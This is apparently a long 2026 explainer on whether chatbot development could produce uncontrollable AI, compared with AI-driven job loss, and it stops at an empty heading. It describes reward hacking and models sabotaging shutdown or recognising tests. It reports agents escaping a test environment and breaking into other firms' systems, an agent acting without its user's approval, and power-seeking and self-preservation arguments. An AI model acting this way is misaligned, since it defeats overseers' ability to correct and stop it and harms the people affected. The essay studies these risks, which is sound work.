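# Could Chatbot Development Lead to an AI Nobody Can Control, and How Does That Worry Compare with Job Loss?

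## How chatbots gave rise to two different worries

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human thought. Two fears have dominated public argument about AI since 30 November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that anyone could talk to in ordinary language. Many people expect AI to take jobs. Others, including some who build it, fear that it will become something nobody can control. Both fears concern the same line of products, and knowing how companies make them makes either fear easier to judge.

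### How a company builds a chatbot

At the core of every current chatbot is a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers feed it an enormous body of text (web pages, books, computer code), and at each position the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. The penalty that training drives down is

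$$-\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{all the tokens before it})$$

The penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Developers choose the data, the size of the model and the penalty, but they don't write the resulting behaviour by hand. Training sets the model's billions of numbers, so engineers cannot simply look up why it gave a particular answer.

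A model at this stage continues text but is not much help to anyone. Type in a question and it may add four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Human feedback is the usual remedy. People write sample answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of its own answers and mark the better one. From those comparisons developers train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer, and they use its scores to push the language model towards answers that people like. The result is a chatbot. (What people like and what is true are not quite the same thing, and the training follows the former.)

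Since about 2024, companies have also relied heavily on training models by rewarding them for completing tasks. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, software checks each result, and training reinforces whatever led to a pass. This is a large part of why recent models can carry out long sequences of steps. It also reinforces ways of passing that the designers did not want, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking.

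### What turns a chatbot into an agent

A chatbot produces text for a person to read. To make an agent, developers let some of that text act as commands, such as to search the web, open a file, run a program or send an email. Another program carries out each command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next step. Stored notes let the model resume a job where it left off. This loop can run for hundreds of steps without a person approving any of them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) defines an agent as software that performs tasks without a need for human supervision.

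Someone who has to move a dental appointment can ask a chatbot to draft an email, then read it and send it. An agent given the same task and access to the person's calendar, inbox and browser opens the dentist's booking page, finds nothing free that week, books a slot the week after, moves a phone call to make room for it, and reports that the job is done. The person never approved moving the phone call.

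The phone call is a minor example of both worries. The agent took a step that its user had not foreseen, which relates to control, and the surgery used to pay a receptionist to answer patients' calls, which relates to job loss.

### What "loss of control" means

Loss of control means that people can no longer steer, correct or stop an AI system. Researchers disagree about how much the term should cover.

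Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take the developer's point of view and start from four kinds of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy set out in 2020. Under explicit control, a system does literally what someone orders. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to the order. Under intention-based control, it works from a model of what the person probably wants. Under delegated control, it acts without orders, based on its estimate of what people would approve. Literal obedience is unsafe because badly worded orders lead to bad results, while full delegation gives up control from the start. Useful systems therefore fall between these extremes, and the latitude that makes them more useful also makes them harder to predict. On this account, developers have lost control when they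 can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does.

Uuk and colleagues describe two ways of losing control of AI, taken from the International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In active loss of control, the system evades or undermines human oversight. Passive loss of control can happen even when the system follows instructions. People hand over important decisions to it, because their competitors are doing so or because they trust the results, until those decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee.

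Loss of control also varies in degree. In a 2025 scheme summarised by Uuk and colleagues, Stix and colleagues grade cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the consequences). A deviation, like the phone call, is low on both. Bounded loss of control is severe, but people can end it. An example would be if agents disabled a hospital's computers for two days, until engineers cut them off. Strict loss of control is severe and hard to end. Much confusion in public argument comes from mixing up these levels, as when people treat a deviation in a test as proof of coming catastrophe, or the absence of catastrophe as proof that deviations are harmless.

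Control is also different from alignment, the match between the aims a system pursues and the aims its developers intended. Uuk and colleagues point out that perfect alignment would be enough for control but is not necessary for it, because safeguards may hold a misaligned system in check, much as a bank can protect its money from a dishonest clerk. The danger in the strict sense requires both a misaligned system and safeguards too weak to contain it.

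Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think that this whole discussion begins in the wrong place. Most writers ask whether people control the AI. Chin and colleagues ask whether people still control what they care about, and they define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That takes four things:

- the freedom to choose goals and change them
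- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
- parts of the system whose own goals do not pull against the whole

People can lose any of these through disruption alone, without an AI gaining control of anything or coming close to superintelligence (ability far beyond the best humans).

The definition is very wide. It implies that a patient stuck with a broken booking system has lost a little control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such situations have existed for a long time. Their conclusion that people can lose control to AI far short of superintelligence is therefore easy to accept, but it lends little support to the strict version. Their insistence on asking who has lost control, and at what level, is more useful, because a company may keep perfect control of its agents while its customers or staff lose some of theirs.

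### Job displacement and misuse

Job displacement is the loss of existing jobs, or of openings that would have existed, because AI does the work. Lost openings do not appear in layoff statistics. For example, when a dental surgery's receptionist retires, the owner may buy an AI booking agent instead of hiring a replacement. Displacement is also a gross figure that leaves out the jobs a new technology creates, so total employment can rise while displacement continues.

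Displacement happens when software does a job well and cheaply enough for a firm to replace a worker, whereas active loss of control happens when AI does not work as its developers intended. This difference is one reason why evidence for one worry often does not apply to the other, although more capable agents could make both worse. Passive loss of control has elements of both, since people stop checking the systems because they perform well.

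Misuse is different again, because a person sets out to do harm and AI helps. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published an essay of nearly 20,000 words that treated these dangers separately. According to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026), Amodei listed large-scale job losses, individuals who make biological weapons with AI's help, authoritarian governments that use it to entrench themselves, and AI that might "go rogue and overpower humanity". The remedies differ because in misuse the system does exactly what its user asks, so making it more obedient makes matters worse. But persuasion and self-copying, two abilities that Uuk and colleagues mention, would help a criminal as well as a misaligned system.

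### From one letter in 2023 to another in 2026

The two worries appeared together early on. On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and, two questions later, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

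No leading laboratory paused. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* noted that few of the laboratories' employees had signed the letter. Some AI ethics researchers objected that the letter overlooked harms that were already occurring.

At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers of a field that his research had helped found. He had worked on neural networks, which include all language models. In interviews he warned about both machines that outthink people and upheaval in the job market.

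On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers and executives signed it, in addition to Hinton, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to the preamble reproduced in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The short statement dropped the earlier concern about jobs and did not explain how AI would cause extinction.

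Three years later, the appeals are coming from people inside the companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other firms' systems. Altman then said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development so that society could "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders. They are concerned about automated AI research. If models take over the work of improving models, capabilities could advance too fast for anyone to understand or control them, but a company or country that slows down alone falls behind. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international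 effort to develop the tools for a deliberate, shared slowdown, though they did not ask for the slowdown itself. Their personal comments vary in how alarmed they are. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race", while John Schulman of Thinking Machines refers only to a possible need for coordination.

Politicians and executives went further in September. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to slow down together until safety work caught up. The most prominent appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), followed eight days later, on 12 September. It named loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as the serious risks, but both of Amodei's reasons for slowing down concerned control. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the second was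 the OpenAI break-in. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could seize computers across the internet. The proposal had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with an employee's access, common limits among companies in democracies, and then agreements with authoritarian states.

Amodei did not back the 2023 pause and still thinks it made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively, so there was little to learn from them. Amodei compares studying them to studying human psychology in bacteria. Amodei thinks today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so extra time would now be useful.

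Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, agreed with Amodei, but President Donald Trump did not. WLRN reports that Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the rules would enrich Anthropic because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. The two complaints cannot both be right about who would lose, and neither bears on whether the danger is real. The executives' interests are a reason to check their warnings but not to dismiss them, since they also see the unreleased models.

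By the end of November the dispute had shifted to how far to restrict AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that this legislation might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build the next one. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, replied that slowing down was not enough.

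### Five questions inside one

The question of whether chatbot development could lead to an AI nobody can control involves several smaller ones, and different evidence bears on each. The first is whether such an AI is possible. Hardly anyone disputes that machines can displace workers, because they have done so many times. Loss of control in the strict sense has no precedent, so the case that it is possible has to rest on theory, laboratory tests and milder incidents.

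Uuk and colleagues use "plausibility" to mean how strong the evidence is and which way it points, and they do not assign it a probability. How likely a disaster is remains a separate question, because someone can think the evidence for one is weak and still put its chance at several per cent, which is high for a disaster of that size.

How soon either harm could occur depends on what agents can already do unaided and how fast that is changing. The timing of job loss also depends on how quickly employers rearrange work around agents. How bad each harm would be depends on its severity and how long it lasts. A person who loses a job may suffer for years and still find another, while loss of control in the strict sense is by definition hard to undo.

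The last question, what anyone can do about it, affects the answers to the others. In the November essay, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI systems and how governments regulate them, so he rejects the comparison to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Training, taxes and labour law likewise affect who loses work and for how long. A forecast of either outcome therefore includes a guess, stated or not, about what people will do in the meantime.

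## Arguments for and against an uncontrollable AI growing out of chatbots

The case that AI could escape human control is a chain of claims, and most of the dispute is over particular links. It concerns active loss of control. (The worry about gradual handover rests on different, mostly economic, reasoning.) The best-known careful version is a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* In outline, the argument goes like this:

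- Agents become very capable, at least at work that brings power, such as hacking, research and persuasion.
- They pursue goals, in the sense that they choose actions for their expected results.
- Training does not reliably fix which goals those are.
- Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so agents with the wrong goals tend to gather resources and resist being stopped.
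- People fail to correct the system in time.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the next. The way companies now train chatbots is relevant to the claims about capability, goals and the reliability of training. Whether most goals favour gaining power is largely a question of decision theory, the study of rational choice, while correction depends on companies and governments.

### Whether language models can become capable enough

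Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power. These systems would not have to outperform people at everything.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, thinks that language models are the wrong road to general intelligence. One of LeCun's arguments is arithmetical. Suppose that each token has a small chance $e$ of taking the answer off course. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens stays on course is then

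$$(1-e)^n$$

LeCun argues that a chatbot's errors accumulate as it generates text. If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 500-token answer has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing no errors. He also argues that text teaches a model too little about the physical world for it to plan well.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing repairs them. Agents now routinely run their code, see it fail and rewrite it, which violates both assumptions. The point about the physical world is harder to dismiss, but breaking into computers, moving money and persuading people do not require a body. How far agents have progressed has to be measured.

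The danger remains even if LeCun is right, because the kind of system he prefers would be more plainly goal-directed than a chatbot. It would model the world and plan actions to meet set objectives, including safety constraints. His objection therefore counts against an uncontrollable AI growing out of today's chatbots, but much less against the possibility that one could exist.

### Whether language models have goals

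Others object that a text predictor cannot want anything. The classic statement of this view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They argue that a language model learns which words tend to go together and uses those probabilities to produce text. It does not intend to communicate anything, and readers supply the meaning. If so, a chatbot that writes "I want to stay switched on" would be reproducing a sentence typical of science fiction without having any aim.

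The usual reply is that the argument requires AI to have goals only in a weak sense. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but its opponent should still expect it to choose winning moves. Bender and colleagues were also writing before companies relied heavily on rewarding models for completed tasks, which favours whatever internal processes get tasks done. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that language models are not very agentic on their own, but points out that they can be part of a larger program that turns their plans into action. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite Cappelen and Josh Dever's bolder position that current models already have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense.

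These replies don't resolve whether an AI's goals would last long enough to matter. An agent that takes its goal from a user's instruction and drops it when the session ends has little reason to prepare for next year. The argument holds only if goals persist, or if many short-lived agents have goals that push them toward the same outcome.

### Why training might produce the wrong goals

One way training can go wrong is reward misspecification, in which developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recalls an agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined the same mistake on a larger scale, where people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible and it gives every living person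 tumours to run more trials.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the agent learns to pursue something that only coincided with it during training. One agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Current training methods leave room for both failures. They reward answers that people like or that pass automatic checks. Developers cannot determine a model's goals by inspecting its billions of numbers. A system with goals that its developers would remove would be more likely to keep those goals if it hid them.

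Thorstad accepts all this but objects that the argument depends on far worse misalignment. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would mind. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else so highly that enough of it outweighs the disempowerment. No known example of misgeneralisation comes close to this, and many of the examples involve very simple systems. Language models, by contrast, have absorbed a great deal of human morality from text. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

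That exchange is good evidence that the model can identify the right answer, but weak evidence of how it would act. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, and this is one. The OpenAI agents that broke into other firms' systems could presumably have explained why breaking in was wrong. Bostrom (2012) gave the general reason for doubt in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example that making a chess program more intelligent will not change its goal if it was built to lose.

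The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, however, and training on human text may still make decent goals much more likely than monstrous ones. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that penalising every visible grab for power during training would do much to prevent power-seeking. So the disagreement is over how large the remaining errors would be in a system far more capable than any yet tested.

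### Why most goals would favour gaining power

Instrumental convergence is an argument for why an AI with a wrong goal could be dangerous. Steve Omohundro described the idea in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its standard form. Some things are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever else they want. The usual examples include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources, information and greater ability.

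A more capable and single-minded version of the agent that moved a dental appointment would illustrate this. It can't book anything if someone closes the session. It would do better with access to the dentist's own diary, and better still if it could cancel other patients' appointments. Keeping the session open and gaining that access would help it even if it had no wish to survive or dominate. Convergence therefore does not depend on an urge to dominate, which LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) is a product of evolution that machines would lack.

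Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together: that power would help agents achieve most goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The first is easy to accept. But money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, and Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice all the others for one. Cappelen and colleagues raise a similar possibility about states, which seek power but do not destroy every rival, perhaps because they care at least modestly about foreigners.

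Thorstad's scruples stop him from robbing banks, but when training is unreliable, it is uncertain whether an AI will have similar scruples. Convergence implies that power will tempt agents, which does not by itself mean catastrophe will follow. How an agent responds depends on its other values and on what it thinks it can get away with.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes one item on the usual list of instrumental goals, the idea that a rational agent must protect its present goals. The argument is that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue anything it wants. A system with no reason to protect its goals would have less reason to resist retraining. The argument does not weaken the case that agents would want resources.

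### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove the intuition in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward. An agent moves between states by choosing actions, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

Suppose an agent can enter either a state called "off", which it can never leave, or a room with two other states, in either of which it can stay for good. If rewards are assigned to these three states at random, each is equally likely to be the best. A patient agent therefore does better to enter the room in two cases out of three. If the room held 99 states, it would do better there in 99 cases out of 100. The agent would usually avoid "off" without any fear of it, because more of the states that could be best are in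 the room.

The definition of power follows the same idea. The power of a state is roughly the reward that an agent could obtain from there onwards, averaged over the different rewards it might care about. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of $n$ options is worth on average

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

so "off" scores 1/2 and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places scores 2/3.

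The theorems do not require evenly spread rewards. They cover any assignment of rewards to states, along with every way of rearranging those rewards among the states. If one action opens up all the options that another does (after relabelling the states), plus more, it is optimal in at least as many of the rearrangements as the other. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with no options, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

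The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and acts perfectly, which no trained system does. "Most" here means most of the mathematically possible reward functions, regardless of which ones a company's training would produce. The theorems cover only keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would also take resources at the expense of others.

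A sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement that the system act perfectly and requires only that changing some setting can redirect it from one outcome to another. In one toy example, a system takes a number from one to six and picks A if the number is one and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. The result does not apply to a system that picks A whatever the setting, because that system is not retargetable. Language models are retargetable, since developers change their behaviour by changing the training. But the theorem counts settings as if developers might choose the training at random, which they do not. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, though he stands by the first paper within its scope.

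### What critics make of the theorems

Thorstad disputes the step from counting reward functions to predicting behaviour. One example replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large sealed network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep in various ways. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and never coming back. If the count did predict behaviour, adding Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting as equivalent to being off, but that concedes that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do.

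The same goes for people. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he would be no more likely to commit a crime against her if blackmail and murder were also options. Values come from a history of learning, which could not easily have produced most rearrangements of them. So the theorems would support a prediction about trained agents only if combined with an account of how training selects goals.

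Dmitri Gallow reaches a related conclusion from decision theory. Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices become more likely. The agent leans towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires and having more choices later. But Gallow finds no reason to give better than even odds that it will promote its own survival or acquire resources. Disempowering humans might even reduce its options, because it would have fewer agents to deal with.

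Gallow's argument depends heavily on its definition of "random", which makes how much the agent likes one possible world independent of how much it likes any other, whereas an agent with real goals tends to value similar outcomes similarly. An agent that wants more of almost anything will find resources useful in most of the worlds it can imagine. Critics also object that Gallow's models include no actions that resemble acquiring resources.

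Tarsney defends a modest version of the thesis, using a model in which an agent maximises the expected value of the outcome in a decision tree, which maps the agent's choices and the chance events that follow them. Tarsney finds that power is a convergent goal in this setting, but that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, money may make some outcomes possible and information others. The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could get the one it most wanted, whatever that was.

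This result is awkward for the argument as a whole because convergence is least informative about the ordinary agents that researchers can study and most informative about an agent close to taking over, which nobody has observed. Tarsney defends only the convergence premise and is unsure how much weight the full argument deserves, because aligning agents may not be hard.

### Whether people would correct the system in time

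Carlsmith argues that a misaligned agent that seeks power would be very different from an ordinary accident because it would work against the people cleaning up. Nuclear contamination is also hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread.

A misaligned AI would still face obstacles. To steal computing power, it would have to get past security systems that may also use AI. Designing new technology takes laboratories and time. Carlsmith expects early failures to alert people, and notes that societies have held back from human cloning and cut back nuclear power after accidents. Correction could still fail if automated research outpaces people's understanding or if cautious developers lose out to competitors, the two fears behind *Pacing the Frontier*. A misaligned system might also behave well for a long time after its release, until seeking power became worth the risk. Humans could also lose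 control without a single AI ruling the world, just as chimpanzees live at the mercy of humans although no one human is in charge.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumptions behind this worry. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to exploit fully because they had to reorganise their work around it. They treat invention, product development and adoption as separate processes, and argue that organisations and laws slow adoption, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that anyone would give great power to a system that misreads its instructions in catastrophic ways, because it would already have failed at many smaller jobs.

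In a later essay with Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that how quickly AI has effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, so their argument no longer relies on AI progress being slow.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the 2025 essay, attributes the essay's popularity to wishful thinking, which has no bearing on whether the essay is right. A stronger objection is that although hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly, an AI company can use a new model for its own research on the day it finishes training, with few outsiders involved. An agent could break out of a test environment before any customer had adopted it. The "normal technology" view is therefore more convincing about job displacement, which requires employers to rearrange work, than about a failure that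 begins inside a laboratory. It is still relevant to how far such a failure could spread.

### Multiplying the steps together

Carlsmith broke the argument into six conditions and estimated the probability that each would hold by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones do. Multiplying these probabilities gives his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by that route.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, about the same conditions. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The table shows both sets of figures, with the running product in the column beside each set.

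| Condition, given those above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, planning, strategically aware systems become feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
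| Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The total changes in proportion to each figure. Doubling Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the difficulty of building safe systems raises the total from about 5 to about 10 per cent. Cutting the chance that damage grows into disempowerment from 40 to 5 per cent, as the superforecasters did, lowers the original total to 0.6 per cent. Anyone who thinks that progress since 2021 has settled feasibility and incentives gets just under 10 per cent with the other figures unchanged.

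But the other figures may change. When Carlsmith estimated how hard it would be to build safe systems, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress. If advanced AI arrives much sooner, researchers will have less time to make it safe.

Carlsmith never put much trust in the exact result. Low and high estimates for each condition gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent, and the central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with Carlsmith's mood. The method also has a known bias towards low totals, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain and so each extra condition tends to pull the total down. For example, the superforecasters' figures for the separate conditions multiply to 0.2 per cent, but the group's overall estimate was 1 per cent.

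Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent "much too low". He objects partly to the form of the calculation, which assumes that disaster requires a series of events. A good outcome might instead require several things to go right. If it required six, each with a chance of 80 per cent, its probability would be only 26 per cent. This example does not show which assumption is correct.

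In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. The superforecasters' lower figures later changed the estimate only a little, partly because Carlsmith did not find their written arguments persuasive. By late 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post announcing a job helping to design Claude's character, Carlsmith gave a double-digit percentage chance that the technology of companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future, and said that no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

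Unlike the others, the last condition depends partly on what makes a future good. The philosopher Adam Bales, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment: AI systems may rule over people, undermine their power to get what they want, or simply play the main part in deciding humanity's future. According to Thorstad, Bales thinks that many such outcomes could fall well short of existential catastrophe. The gap between 95 and 40 per cent may therefore reflect different values more than different predictions.

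### The case for near-certain disaster

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

They start from the fact that companies train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece. They argue that an AI made this way will want strange things that nobody asked for. Their main analogy is evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes. Humans ended up with a taste for sweetness that once led them to energy-rich food, and then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful could end up wanting something only loosely connected with human welfare, and the best way of getting it would leave no place for humans. The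 AI would not have to hate anyone for this to happen, because it would have its own uses for the planet's energy and materials.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would get only one try. Developers can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but the first system able to defeat humanity has to be safe from the start, and lessons from weaker ones may not apply to it. They do not claim to know how such a system would win, just as someone playing a far better chess program can predict losing without predicting the moves. They therefore call for an international ban on further development.

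The philosopher William MacAskill objects that evolution is a poor analogy, since developers can watch a model's behaviour in many situations, choose its training data and correct it. Carlsmith had already made a similar point, that humans control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. MacAskill also argues that the book moves from imperfect alignment to catastrophic misalignment without justifying the step, a gap that Thorstad finds in the argument generally. His other criticism is that the book relies on a sudden jump in capability. If capabilities rise gradually, developers may be able to learn from many systems that are almost dangerous, and use other AI systems to help with monitoring.

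Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a gradual approach still ends in a first real test. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether lessons from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones. Their book makes a good case that they might not. But to justify the near-certainty in its title, it would have to show that those lessons will almost surely fail, and an analogy with evolution is too weak to show that.

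### Which steps evidence can test

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's conditions as narrower claims, for instance that some systems will be able to distinguish training from use. Such claims are easier to check than a forecast for 2070.

Capability is the easiest to measure, since researchers can give agents long tasks and see which ones they finish. Experiments can also show whether training leaves models with aims that nobody intended, and whether models resist shutdown or seek more access than a task needs. Incidents outside the laboratory provide evidence on the same questions under less artificial conditions, and also show how quickly people notice problems.

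Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. A model that sabotages its own shutdown shows that such behaviour is possible, at least in that setting. But a model that behaves well may be safe, or it may have recognised the test. Good behaviour is better evidence if the model cannot tell it is being tested, or if researchers can examine its reasoning as well as its actions.

There is least evidence on whether serious damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' estimates also differ most on this question, by a factor of eight. Contained incidents offer some information about how well people respond, but less about how they would respond to a system they could not contain.

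## Economic theory of job loss, and how mass automation could weaken human control

A worker can lose a job to an AI that does exactly what its owner wants, so the theory of job loss does not depend on the claims about wrong goals and power-seeking. Economists start from the tasks that make up a job. They disagree about AI largely because they make different assumptions about how many tasks machines will take over and what will be left for people. If very little is left, job loss could itself lead to a loss of human control.

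### How the same technology can cut jobs or create them

The standard model, set out in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may be able to do. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of a nurse. AI might chart patients' vital signs and order supplies by itself, and it might help the nurse draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient. It could also create new tasks, such as checking how well an AI decides which patients are most urgent.

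Automation takes tasks away from workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It also lowers costs, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the tasks machines can't do. New tasks for people also create work, which is called the reinstatement effect. These effects don't necessarily balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States, new tasks appeared roughly as fast as existing ones were automated from 1947 to 1987, but only about half as fast from 1987 to 2017.

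Mediocre automation can be worse for workers than excellent automation. Suppose a dental surgery replaces its receptionist with a phone system that costs almost as much. The receptionist loses their wage, but dentistry gets hardly any cheaper, so patients have little extra money to spend on things that would create other jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of automation "so-so."

Whether an occupation shrinks or grows can depend on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose 100 people prepare tax returns and 100 translate documents, each completing 1,000 jobs a year. AI then lets all of them work twice as fast, and competition halves their prices. Few people need a second tax return, so sales of returns rise by only a fifth. But many firms that never bothered to translate their manuals now do, and sales of translations triple.

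| | Either occupation before AI | Tax returns after | Translations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs sold in a year | 100,000 | 120,000 | 300,000 |
| Jobs completed per worker | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Workers needed | 100 | 60 | 150 |

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, written $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1 per cent fall in price. If output per worker rises by a factor of $g$ and the price falls in proportion, employment changes by a factor of

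$$g^{\varepsilon-1}$$

Employment therefore falls if the elasticity is below 1, as with the tax returns (about 0.26), and rises if it is above 1, as with the translations (about 1.58). In practice, prices usually fall by less than this, because firms have costs other than labour and may keep some of the savings as profit.

### What exposure scores measure

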